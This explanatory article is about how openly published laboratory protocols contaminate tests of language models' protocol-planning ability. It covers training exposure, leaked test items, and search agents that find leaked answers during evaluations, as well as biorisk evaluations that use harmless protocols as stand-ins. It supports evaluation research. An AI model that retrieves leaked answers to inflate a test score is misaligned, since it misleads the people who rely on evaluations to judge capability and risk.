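# Published Laboratory Protocols and the Contamination of Tests of Protocol Planning

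## Laboratory protocols, where they are published, and how models are tested on them

A laboratory protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, with the materials, quantities, times and temperatures needed to carry it out. Biologists write protocols for their own groups, publish them so that others can repeat the work, and constantly copy, shorten and amend one another's. In recent years researchers have also used published protocols to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can plan laboratory work. The answer matters to scientists who want help with experiments, and to people who worry that the same help could reach someone trying to make a biological weapon. The tests are hard to interpret because many of them are based on texts that are freely available online. A model may have been trained on those texts, so a high score may reflect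 recall rather than planning.

### What a protocol contains

Articles in the journal *Nature Protocols* include a full list of reagents and equipment, timing information and step-by-step procedures, according to the journal's entry in the ICTS library catalogue. Entries on protocols.io, a website where scientists post their own methods, can be much plainer. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) describes them as a title, a description and a list of instructions. The paper's 100 biology protocols, chosen from the site, averaged 12.5 steps and 641 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a page of text.

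The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine way of making millions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, gives a convenient example. Suppose the goal is to copy 1,000 base pairs from a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA. A protocol for this could read:

1. On ice, mix 12.5 µL of 2× Taq master mix, 1.25 µL of each of the two primers (10 µM), 1 µL of plasmid DNA (1 ng/µL) and 9 µL of water, for a total of 25 µL.
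2. Heat to 95 °C for 2 minutes.
3. Run 30 cycles of 95 °C for 30 seconds, 55 °C for 30 seconds and 72 °C for 1 minute.
4. Hold at 72 °C for 5 minutes, then cool to 4 °C.
5. Run 5 µL on an agarose gel beside a size marker and look for a single band at 1,000 base pairs.

At 95 °C, the two strands of the DNA separate. At 55 °C, the primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the two ends of the stretch to be copied, attach to the separated strands. This temperature suits primers that would fall off at about 60 °C. At 72 °C, the enzyme Taq extends the primers into full copies at roughly 1,000 bases a minute, so one minute is enough here, and a target three times as long would need about three. Like most protocols, this one doesn't explain why the step takes one minute.

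### The main repositories

The methods sections of research articles are often too brief to work from. A group of postdoctoral researchers at Stanford launched the journal Bio-protocol in 2011 to address this problem, according to the journal's *About Us* page. An undated entry from COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, gives the number of peer-reviewed protocols in the journal as approximately 5,000. All are free to read, but the terms of reuse differ. Under Bio-protocol's *Open Access Policy*, articles submitted since March 2023 carry one of two standard Creative Commons reuse licences: CC BY, which permits any use that credits the author, or CC BY-NC, which rules out commercial use. Most older articles remain under an exclusive licence to the journal.

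The largest open collection is protocols.io, which began in 2014. The publisher Springer Nature bought it in 2023. O'Donoghue and colleagues found over 9,000 public protocols there when they drew their sample. By December 2025 the site had more than 23,000, according to the press release *Springer Nature helps streamline researcher workflows and boost open sharing* (2025). Authors who publish on the site use a Creative Commons licence by default, according to Springer Nature's guide *How to share your research protocols and methods openly*.

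Protocol Exchange, an older open repository from the same publisher, has merged into protocols.io. Springer Nature announced the merger in *Springer Nature makes open research easier for authors via simplified protocols offering* (2024), closing Protocol Exchange to new submissions and transferring its contents. In the same announcement, it reported more than 155,000 protocols and methods across its platforms. Nearly half were private documents on protocols.io, so much written laboratory practice has never been public.

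Two large journals, *Nature Protocols* and *JoVE*, keep most of their protocols behind a subscription. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, lists 3,392 works for *Nature Protocols* and marks the journal as not fully open access. *JoVE*, which pairs written protocols with films of the procedure, advertises more than 16,000 publications and classes about 10% of its video articles as free or open. However, authors funded by the US National Institutes of Health can place their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, a free public archive, according to JoVE's *Access and Publication Policies*.

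Cell Press, the publisher of *Cell*, has run an open-access protocol journal, *STAR Protocols*, since 2020. Research papers in its other journals have a methods section in a fixed format called STAR Methods, which stands for structured, transparent and accessible reporting. According to Elsevier's page *STAR methods*, a central part of the format is the Key Resources Table, which lists the essential details of the resources used. Test writers draw on these methods sections as well as on protocols.io.

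Software can read much of this material as easily as people can. *Explore features of protocols.io platform* describes programming interfaces through which other programs can fetch and export entries, and Anthropic's *protocols.io* page offers a connector that lets the company's chatbot Claude search the repository during a conversation. In *llms.txt*, a plain-text file addressed to AI developers, protocols.io permits them to retrieve public protocols when a model is answering a question but forbids them to train models on the same pages. The file adds that Creative Commons licences do not permit machine learning unless they say so explicitly. A developer could read CC BY more generously, since Bio-protocol's policy describes it as allowing use in any format and for any purpose, and does not mention machine learning. Such a file is only a request, so it does not stop a program from downloading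 the pages, and it does not remove copies that already exist elsewhere.

### How one procedure comes to exist in many copies

The same method can appear on the web many times. A scientist describes it briefly in a research article, and the journal may then encourage a fuller account. Bio-protocol reports that eLife, the *Science* family and several other journals recommend that their authors send it detailed protocols. The full account then appears on Bio-protocol's site, in PubMed Central and in Europe PMC, and the authors may also post it in their university's repository. On protocols.io, every revision should have its own DOI, a permanent identifier, so that earlier versions stay retrievable. The site now also automatically translates public protocols into French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Japanese.

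Editors try to limit repetition. Bio-protocol avoids protocols that it or another protocol journal has already covered in detail, unless there are significant differences. This rule still allows variants, and it does not apply outside the journals. For a procedure as common as the PCR above, enzyme suppliers' manuals, course handouts and laboratory websites contain many more versions that differ by a few degrees or seconds. Versions also vary in how much they explain, and O'Donoghue and colleagues observe that one author may describe in a single line a technique that another describes in several paragraphs.

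A user named eamag has also posted a dataset of all the protocols from a public protocols.io collection on GitHub to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The protocols are stored as text, with the steps already separated into a list.

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes BioProCorpus, the most thorough collection of this kind, assembled at Peking University. It holds 26,933 full-text protocols in 16 fields of biology, from Bio-protocol, Protocol Exchange, JoVE, *Nature Protocols*, protocols.io and the Morimoto Lab, a single research group. The team removed duplicates and leftover web formatting, extracted titles, keywords and steps, and used indentation and symbols to work out which sub-steps belonged to which step. From these protocols they produced 556,171 test and training items. They released only the 380,697 that came from publicly licensed sources, which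 suggests that licensing limited what they could share more than what they could collect.

If a university group can do this, an AI company can too. The collection is also small by the standards of AI training. The 26,933 protocols would come to about 17 million tokens at the average length O'Donoghue and colleagues measured. Journal protocols are longer, so the total may be several times higher. But large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so leaving the protocols out would save a developer almost nothing.

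### Training data and cutoff dates

To make a language model, a developer first gathers a large body of text, much of it web pages collected by crawlers, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. If a PCR protocol in the training text includes "72 °C for 1 minute", training makes "minute" more probable after "72 °C for 1", and training on similar protocols from the web shifts the numbers in much the same direction.

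Repeating this procedure over the whole body of text gives the model grammar, facts and some ability to reason, and the model can also memorize the exact wording of passages that recur often. The finished model consists of the adjusted numbers and does not include the documents themselves. An outsider therefore cannot look up whether a certain protocol was in its training text, and developers seldom publish a full list of what they used.

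The training cutoff date is the date at which a model's training text ends. A model with a December cutoff cannot have learned a protocol in training if the protocol first appeared the following March. An older protocol may or may not be in the training text, depending on whether web crawlers saved it. The date on a protocols.io entry may be that of its latest version, and the same steps may have been available for years in a thesis or on a laboratory's website. Developers usually continue to train a model after the main stage, on worked examples and ratings of its answers, and this material can be newer than most of the training text. A model with a search tool can also read a protocol published last week, whatever its cutoff.

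### Four kinds of test

In most tests of protocol skill, a model must write a protocol, put the steps of an existing one in order, find an error in one, or modify one for a new purpose.

Writing a protocol is the most open of these tasks. For the PCR example, the model would be given the goal and perhaps the primers, and would have to supply the mixture and the temperature programme. Researchers differ in how much help they give. O'Donoghue and colleagues gave the model a title, a short description and a set of permitted actions in pseudocode, a program-like notation, from which it had to assemble the procedure. In the generation task of Liu and colleagues, the prompt already contains the content of the steps and the model organises it into a complete protocol, so the task is closer to editing. The CloningQA tasks in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) are more demanding because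 the model must write a complete plan for joining pieces of DNA, including the design or choice of the DNA and enzymes. Software then simulates the plan to check whether it would give the requested product.

In step-ordering tests, a program shuffles the steps of a protocol and the model has to put them back in order. Liu and colleagues do this with the main steps of a protocol and with the sub-steps inside one of them. Some orderings follow from the chemistry, because nobody can run a PCR product on a gel before making it. Others are closer to convention, such as whether the water or the primers go into the tube first.

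Error-finding tests use altered versions of working protocols. Liu and colleagues have a language model make a small change, such as to a numerical value, and ask the model under test whether the text is correct. Laurent and colleagues employ biologists to introduce an error that would clearly spoil the experiment, then describe the bad result to the model and ask for its cause. In the PCR example, the altered protocol might allow 5 seconds at 72 °C instead of 1 minute, and the bad result would be a gel with no band at 1,000 base pairs. ProtocolQA2, the protocol section of LABBench2, has 125 such items.

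In a modification task, the goal or the circumstances change and the model must write a protocol to match. For example, if the target grows from 1,000 to 3,000 base pairs, the time at 72 °C has to increase. In a related task, O'Donoghue and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, design new protocols from steps retrieved from existing ones, and they successfully carried out one of the new protocols in their laboratory.

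These formats depend on published text to different degrees. CloningQA uses a simulator to judge answers. In BioProBench, Liu and colleagues took every correct answer directly from the protocol they used to build the question. They describe their test items as held out because they kept them separate from the dataset's training portion, but the source protocols had all appeared in the same six collections.

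### Harmless protocols as stand-ins for dangerous ones

AI companies use some of these tests to judge how dangerous a model is. Laurent and colleagues note that OpenAI made its own open-response version of ProtocolQA, the forerunner of ProtocolQA2. OpenAI has reported scores on this version among its checks for biological risk. The test covers ordinary laboratory work, using harmless protocols in place of hazardous ones that require similar skills.

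Testers have good practical reasons to use harmless protocols in place of hazardous ones. To grade answers about a hazardous procedure, they would need a correct and complete account of it, which would itself be dangerous to write, store and send to graders. Developers also train their models to refuse hazardous requests, so a low score could reflect refusal rather than lack of ability. With a harmless protocol, outside scientists can check the questions and repeat the test, and a laboratory can try out a model's proposed plan. The method assumes that skill with harmless protocols carries over to hazardous ones. This is plausible for general technique, since keeping a culture sterile or working out why a PCR failed is much the same task whatever the purpose of the work. It is less certain for procedures that require specialised handling, which a test on routine protocols would not cover.

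Routine protocols exist in many open copies, while hazardous material is likely to be scarcer in the same places. Protocol Exchange, for example, screened submissions for possible health or biosecurity risks. A model could therefore do well on a routine protocol used as a stand-in by recalling its text, from training or from a search during the test, and have no comparable text to recall for the hazardous procedure. If it did well because it can plan, that skill might carry over to the hazardous procedure. Testers cannot tell from the score whether the model recalled the protocol or planned it. For ProtocolQA2, Laurent and colleagues let their biologists submit protocols of their own, some of them unpublished, but took the others from protocols.io and STAR Methods.

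## How a published protocol can reach the model's answer

Suppose a model has to explain why the PCR protocol above gives no band when the step at 72 °C lasts only 5 seconds. It could work out the answer from the enzyme's speed. It could also have met the answer, or something close to it, in one of five ways:

- Source exposure: the original protocol, with its 1-minute step, was in the training text, although the test question was not.
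- Item leakage: the question itself or its answer was in the training text, for instance because someone had posted the test online.
- Exposure to a near copy or later version: the training text lacked this protocol but included a close relative, such as a course handout with the same steps at 56 °C instead of 55 °C.
- Training on tasks of the same form: the developer trained the model on many other questions about spoiled protocols, none of them about this one.
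- Search-time contamination: the model has a search tool and opens the original protocol, or a page with the answer, during the test.

Contamination is any exposure of a model to the test material, or to the text behind it, that stops the model's score from measuring what the testers want to measure. Training on similar tasks is a borderline case, because it can teach a real skill as well as patterns specific to one test.

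### Why deleting the test questions leaves the source in place

A model's training text can include every protocol a test draws on but none of the test's questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how two models that anyone can download scored on the company's open-response version of ProtocolQA, whose 108 error-finding questions are based on common published protocols. The models' main training text ends in June 2024, and Laurent and colleagues published the original questions that July, so the text is very unlikely to contain them. The protocols behind the questions, however, were already online.

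Developers who check for contamination tend to look for the test questions in the training data. In a thorough example from outside biology, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. The comparison used the problem statement or user's request from each test item and left out the reference answers.

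Such a check would find any page that repeats the PCR question about the missing band, and the developer could delete that page. The original protocol would stay in the training text because it doesn't mention a missing band, even though its line "72 °C for 1 minute" is the answer. Some error-finding questions quote most of the altered protocol, so a filter for long identical passages might catch the original page too. But the filter would miss paraphrased versions, and it would have almost nothing to match in a writing test, where the question gives only the goal.

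Canary strings have the same limitation. These are unusual sequences of characters that test writers put in their files so that developers can recognise them and leave them out of training. They work only if everyone who passes the test on keeps the string. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found copies of two well-known tests from which third parties had removed the string. A canary string in the test file also doesn't mark the source protocol, which somebody else published years earlier.

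Thinning out the training text may not help much either, because a protocol that exists in many copies can survive the removal of half of them. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found similar scores on biology tests. This is weak evidence, since the two models differ in other respects.

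Item leakage is sometimes deliberate. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm, so they trained it further on several public test sets. These included BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the cloning questions from LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. They then tested the model on other questions, so the leakage doesn't invalidate their results. But a BioLP-bench score for that version of the model would be very weak evidence of its ability to find mistakes in protocols.

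### Near copies and later versions

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes SciRecipe, a dataset for training and testing models that write protocols. Many of the over 23,000 protocols collected for it from *Nature Protocols*, Bio-protocol and protocols.io were near copies of one another, with slight changes to the same experiment. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model has in effect seen the test protocol.

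To prevent this, they used a language model to turn each protocol's title into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then grouped the protocols with the most similar lists and removed the redundant ones. This should group "Plasmid miniprep" with "Small-scale preparation of plasmid DNA". It's less likely to match either one with a protocol called "Cloning a fluorescent reporter" whose first half is the same plasmid preparation, because the titles have little in common.

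How much a near copy helps depends on the question. In a step-ordering test, it is usually as good as the original because the order doesn't change. In the PCR example, almost any protocol for a target of this length shows that 5 seconds is far too short. But if the question asks for the exact temperature in one particular protocol, a near copy can lead the model to a wrong answer, because it may give the 56 °C it learned from the handout.

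### Practice on tasks of the same form

A model can also improve its score on a test without having seen any version of the test's protocols. The simplest way is to train it on one part of a dataset and test it on another. For example, training on the training portion of BioProBench (Liu and colleagues) exposes a model to the question formats used in the test portion.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to find errors in protocols because early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at this task. For practice material, they had o3, another OpenAI model, plant errors in protocols from the internet. This task is very close to ProtocolQA's, but in this case, at least, a large amount of practice did not raise the model to the expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI reported a median score of 42% for 19 PhD scientists.

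Sun and colleagues had more success. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on SciRecipe and called the result Thoth. On their own test of protocol writing, the average score rose from 34.3 to 52.1. ChatGPT-4o, the best of the other models, scored 48.4, and GPT-5 scored 32.8.

So small a model is unlikely to have become a much better planner of experiments than GPT-5. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, partly explains its results. In this stage, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sun and colleagues gave higher scores to protocols that resembled the reference in number of steps, order and content. When they removed the reward for matching the number of steps, the model's average fell to 35.3, barely above that of the model they had started from.

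Some of that fall was a real loss of quality, because the model then wrote protocols that were too long or incomplete. But Thoth had also learned how finely this test's reference answers divide up the work, information unavailable to GPT-5. Thoth learned more than the format, since it also beat its starting model by an average of 10.9% on three outside tests, including LAB-Bench.

When the practice questions are less like the test, the gain on protocols seems to be smaller. Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, made 345,000 questions from 77,700 research articles and used about 150,000 of them for reinforcement learning, again on Qwen3-8B. The model's score on ProtocolQA rose from 42.7% to 46.2%, which is about four more correct answers out of 108, and the margins of error overlap slightly. On a set of questions about DNA and protein sequences, the same training raised the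 score from 8.4% to 22.3%.

Training a model on examples of a task can improve its performance on that task. *Task Contamination* (2023) compares two chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, with LLaMA, the model they were built from, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna, whose additional training data contained 33 examples of this task, beat LLaMA by 10.6%, while Alpaca, whose additional data contained none, beat it by 3.1%. The two chatbots' training also differed in other ways, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

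*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, in which testers give every model the same practice on a task before comparing them. The result can depend heavily on the practice material, and in specialised fields experts have to write that material at considerable cost. The paper proposes a version that needs no separate training set. For protocols, equal practice would remove one model's advantage in knowing the format, but not an advantage from having read the source protocols.

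### How much exposure adds to a score

If testers knew which protocols a model had seen, the effect on its score would look easy to calculate. Suppose that a test uses 100 source protocols and the model has seen 60 of them. It answers correctly on 80% of the seen protocols and 50% of the others. Its score is

0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 50% = 48% + 20% = 68%.

This score is 18 points above the model's score on unseen material. If a model has seen a share *p* of the protocols and gets a fraction *s* of those right and *u* of the rest, its score is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*. The excess over *u* is *p*(*s* − *u*), which here is 0.60 × 30 = 18 points.

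It is tempting to conclude that exposure inflated the score by 18 points. That would be correct only if the model would have scored 50% on the 60 seen protocols as well, had it never seen them. It probably would have done better. People copy common procedures more often, so these are more likely to be in the training text, and common procedures also tend to be easier. Textbooks explain why they work, and they contain fewer unusual steps. The same 80% and 50% can arise when exposure has no effect at all:

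| | Seen in training | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Routine protocols | 42 of 42 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Specialised protocols | 6 of 18 right | 10 of 30 right |
| All protocols | 48 of 60 right (80%) | 20 of 40 right (50%) |

Here the model gets every routine protocol right and a third of the specialised ones, whether or not it has seen them. It would score 68% even if it had seen none of the 100. It scores 30 points higher on the seen protocols because 70% of them are routine, compared with 25% of the unseen ones.

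To avoid this mistake, testers have to compare seen and unseen protocols of the same kind, length and difficulty. If a gap of 10 points remained, the inflation would be 0.60 × 10, or 6 points. But testers seldom know which protocols a model has seen, and checks for memorised text give only indirect evidence.

One way to match the difficulty of old and new questions is to give both sets to people. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this for web research, with questions modelled on an older test, BrowseComp, but about facts from the previous 90 days. Human testers needed about the same time for both sets and solved a similar number, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. The models scored about 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions, even with search tools. Since people found the two sets about equally hard, this gap is good evidence that the models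 had already learned many of the older answers. Test writers could do the same with old and new protocols if they had enough biologists to answer both sets.

### Finding the text during the test

Search-time contamination is easier to study than exposure in training, because testers can record which pages a model opens. They can also block a page and ask the same question again, which solves the matching problem.

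Han and colleagues at Scale AI looked for cases in which three search agents from Perplexity had retrieved a copy of the test itself from Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, this happened for about 3.4% of questions. On two other tests the rate was between 1% and about 4%. The agents were clearly more accurate on the affected questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again, and accuracy fell by approximately 15%.

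The rerun also showed an effect that did not appear in the simpler comparison. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agents did no better on affected questions than on others, but one agent did worse on the affected questions after it lost access to the copies.

If the leak added 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, it raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. That can matter when two leading models have very close scores, but it wouldn't make a weak model look strong. The problem also depends on the search tool. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

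In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three kinds of leak. An agent may find only signs of the test, such as a web address containing the test's name. It may find text around the question, such as the article the test writer took it from. Or it may find the question together with its answer. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions and estimated that leaks inflated its performance by up to 4%.

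The rates varied widely. In MedMCQA, an old and much-copied set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test. Leaks inflate a score only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, and Gemini Deep Research scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can't have added much.

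Finding the source text without the answer did not consistently help the agent. In MedMCQA, it did worse on such questions than on those where it had found only signs of the test. This may be another matching problem, since an agent probably searches longer and finds more pages when a question is hard.

Protocol tests are likely to be more vulnerable than medical ones. A medical question is a different text from the article behind it, so a model that has the article still has to reason from one to the other. But an error-finding question is the source protocol with a change in it, so a model that opens the original can compare the two and see that 1 minute was changed to 5 seconds, without knowing anything about the enzyme.

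Restricting a model to reputable scientific sources does not solve this. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent with access to curated sources such as the PubMed index of biomedical papers. They found no leaks when it answered 100 medical exam questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, their appendix reports leaks for 65 of 100 questions, but their main text gives the rate as 78%. The leaks came from the overlap between the collection the agent searched and the one used to write the questions. A chatbot connected to protocols.io would have the same problem with questions made from that site.

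The same overlap may explain part of a result in BioProBench. Liu and colleagues built an agent that looks up passages in their collection of protocols before it answers. On their own multiple-choice questions, made from the same collection, accuracy rose by 15 points to 85%. On 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, it rose from 60% to 64%. If the source protocols of the test questions were still in the collection, the agent could look up many of the answers directly. But the LAB-Bench questions also differ in kind, and looking things up may help less with them.

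*ProtoAct* (2026), on turning written protocols into instructions for laboratory robots, prevents the overlap by keeping test protocols out of the collection that its system can consult. It annotated 22 cell culture protocols from protocols.io, put two in that collection, and used the other 20 only for testing. A test protocol can still share many steps with one in the collection.

### Safeguards when models may search

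OpenAI let its models browse the web while they answered ProtocolQA and a set of virology questions, and used three safeguards. It removed search results that came from blocked domains. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checked the browsing records and flagged apparent cheating. Staff then reviewed all the flagged runs by hand.

A block list covers only the sites the tester has thought of. Bio-protocol's articles are also in PubMed Central and Europe PMC, and blocking those archives would cut the model off from much of the legitimate literature. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for whole tests, scores fell much less than when they switched search off. Most of the larger fall came from the model no longer being able to do honest research, but they suspect that some came from losing access to copies of the questions in papers, blogs and mirror sites.

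The manual review covers only the runs that the classifier flags, so its value depends on how much the classifier misses. Wang and colleagues checked their automatic detector of leaked answers against human judgements on 160 questions. It raised no false alarms but missed 17% of the leaks. Detection is harder in protocol tests because some searches are legitimate. A competent scientist would read an enzyme supplier's manual, but opening the protocol from which the test writer made the question defeats the purpose of the test. The two can be hard to tell apart because the manual and the protocol may contain the same line about 72 °C.

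Leaks have also turned up in developers' own tests. Anthropic lowered a published score from 86.81% to 86.57% after its models found leaked answers by searching.

A tester might instead allow only pages from before the source protocol appeared, but search engines' date filters can let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examines these filters for forecasting questions, where a model must predict an event from information available beforehand. The pages retrieved still revealed the answer to 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's. Some pages had been updated after their listed date, and others linked to newer articles. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones. A date limit would also let through any earlier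 version of the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents and that developers publish the full record of searches and pages visited. In a closed collection, testers can remove the source protocols and look for near copies before the test begins. They could then run each question with and without the source protocol in the collection to measure how much the model gained from finding it.

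## The difference between reproducing a protocol and planning one

A model that answers correctly without access to the source protocol may still have learned the text in training instead of planning its answer. Reproduction means repeating a known protocol, verbatim or paraphrased, without working out why its steps suit the goal. Planning means choosing and ordering steps based on the goal and the constraints, so that the plan changes when they change. Many answers fall between the two.

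### A scale from recall to planning

The PCR protocol for copying 1,000 base pairs from a plasmid can illustrate the range from reproducing a protocol to planning one. Verbatim recall is the least demanding task. A model given a request for the protocol repeats a text from its training data, down to "72 °C for 1 minute", which only requires continuing a familiar sequence of words. Paraphrasing also requires information about which expressions are equivalent, for instance that "heat to 95 °C" and "denature the DNA" can describe the same step. The quantities, times and order stay the same, and the task doesn't require any understanding of what the steps are for.

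Filling a known template with new values takes more than reproducing a protocol. For a target of 3,000 base pairs, the model has to find the one time in the protocol that depends on length and extend it. If the reaction volume doubles to 50 µL, the model has to double every volume in the mixture and leave the temperatures alone. Programs worked in a similar way long before language models. MOLGEN was an early project on planning experiments in molecular genetics. Stefik recalls that the program written by his fellow student Peter Friedland found a relevant "skeletal plan" and then refined it.

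Recombination joins steps from different protocols. Suppose a biologist wants to copy the same stretch of DNA straight from a bacterial colony and then have the product sequenced. One protocol explains how to start from a colony, another covers the PCR, and a third describes how to clean up DNA for sequencing. The model must check that each step produces what the next one needs. The first heating may have to last longer because it must also break open the cells. Leftover primers do no harm on a gel but would interfere with sequencing, so the clean-up has to come before it. O'Donoghue and colleagues carried out a protocol of this kind, which GPT-4 had designed from retrieved steps.

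Adaptation under a constraint means changing a known protocol that can't be used as written. Suppose the PCR machine is free for only an hour. The programme holds its temperatures for 2 + 30 × 2 + 5 = 67 minutes, and heating and cooling between them might add another 13. A model that shortened every step in proportion could ruin the experiment, because Taq would no longer have time to finish each copy. Cutting the cycles from 30 to 20 brings the total down to about 56 minutes with little loss of product. If the plasmid is 4,000 base pairs long, 1 ng of it contains over 200 million copies, and 20 rounds of near-doubling are enough to use up the primers. Finding this solution requires knowing what each step does and which steps can be cut.

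A goal with no published procedure is at the top of the scale. For example, a model might have to work out which of three plasmids is in each of three unlabelled tubes, given the plasmids' DNA sequences and four old primers. It could look for a pair of primers that gives a product of 400 base pairs from one plasmid, 1,000 from another and nothing from the last. It would then need a control reaction that is sure to give a band, since an empty lane on the gel could also mean that the PCR had failed. Each step is routine, but it is difficult to work out which measurement would identify the tubes and how to interpret each possible result.

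The same answer can come from different levels of the scale. A model trained on a web page about quick PCR may reproduce the 20-cycle programme word for word, so testers can't tell from a task's wording how a model will solve it.

### From a high score to the ability to plan

Someone who takes a high score as proof of planning relies on an argument like this:

1. The model answers most of the test questions correctly.
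2. It could not do so without planning.
3. The questions are a fair sample of the laboratory work of interest.
4. Therefore, the model can plan laboratory work of that kind.

The first premise is usually the safest, although it depends on the grading. The second is far more plausible for people than for models. Chollet (2019) uses chess to explain why in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a chess program would need such abilities too. But in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with methods useful for little besides similar board games.

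A student who can supply 100 correct protocols has almost certainly learned something about why they work, because few people could memorise so much text without understanding it. Neural networks don't have this limitation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes experiments in which networks learned random labels for millions of examples, where there was no rule to discover. It compares a model that has seen the test questions to a student who finds the answer key online.

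The third premise can fail even if the model did plan its answers. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", so much depends on how the task is described. A model that recites protocols has the capability to supply working protocols for common procedures, but it would be a mistake to credit it with producing them for any goal it is given. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers use only Yuan vases, the result is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Similarly, success with routine published protocols is evidence about unusual laboratory work only if the two demand similar skills.

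A high score on a test of protocol planning is some evidence that a model can plan, but it is strong evidence only if a model that relies on recall would probably do badly on the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that the test uses published protocols, and that a model that plans has a 90% chance of a high score while a model that only recalls has an 80% chance. A tester who considered the two equally likely beforehand should respond to a high score by putting the probability that the model plans at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or 53%. If the protocols were unpublished and the chances were 85% and 10%, the probability would be 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10), or 89%.

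### Chollet's distinction between skill and generalisation

Chollet argues that AI researchers wanted to measure intelligence but have mostly measured skill, meaning performance at a particular task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its developers built into it and how much practice it has had. Developers can use built-in knowledge or training data to give a system almost any level of skill at a task without improving its ability to handle anything new.

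His example is a hashtable, a data structure that stores pairs of inputs and outputs. This one matches each new input to the most similar stored input and returns the output paired with it. With enough examples, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited training data. But its ability to generalise would stay the same, because that depends only on its fixed rule for judging similarity.

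A system could reproduce protocols without planning them by using a lookup table that returns the closest stored protocol. For a PCR of 1,050 base pairs, it would return the protocol for 1,000, which would probably work. For 3,000 base pairs, it would return the same protocol if it had nothing closer, and the reaction would fail. Adding a protocol for 3,000 base pairs would fix this case but wouldn't help with 8,000. The system's score on a test of common requests would still keep rising as developers added protocols.

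Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new cases of a familiar task, such as a target of a slightly different length. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A model needs flexibility to handle the one-hour limit and the unlabelled tubes if nobody prepared it for them. A protocol test does not require extreme generalisation, which extends to entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 Chollet judged that deep-learning systems generalised only locally. He was referring to systems such as OpenAI Five, which played a video game, and he left open that later ones might do better, so his judgement is weak evidence about current language models.

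His distinction between what a system has encountered and what its developers have encountered is more useful here. A strict test of flexibility requires a task that is new to both. When Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into protocols as practice for gpt-oss, the developers knew what kind of question the model would face. If a model does well after such practice, its performance may partly reflect the developers' foresight.

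*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. People who test protocol planning don't have to settle this, because they need only the narrower point that a score is hard to interpret without knowing what practice preceded it.

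### An operational criterion

Since testers seldom know what a model has practised, they need a criterion they can apply to its answers alone. A suitable one is that a planner's output changes when a relevant fact changes and stays put when an irrelevant one does. For the PCR protocol, this could mean:

| Change in the request | What a planner should do |
|---|---|
| The target is 3,000 base pairs long instead of 1,000 | Extend the step at 72 °C to about 3 minutes and expect a band at 3,000 |
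| The primers fall off at 65 °C instead of 60 °C | Raise the 55 °C step to about 60 °C |
| The person asking is a student instead of a professor | Keep the same protocol |
| The plasmid came from a colleague instead of a supplier, at the same purity and concentration | Keep the same protocol |

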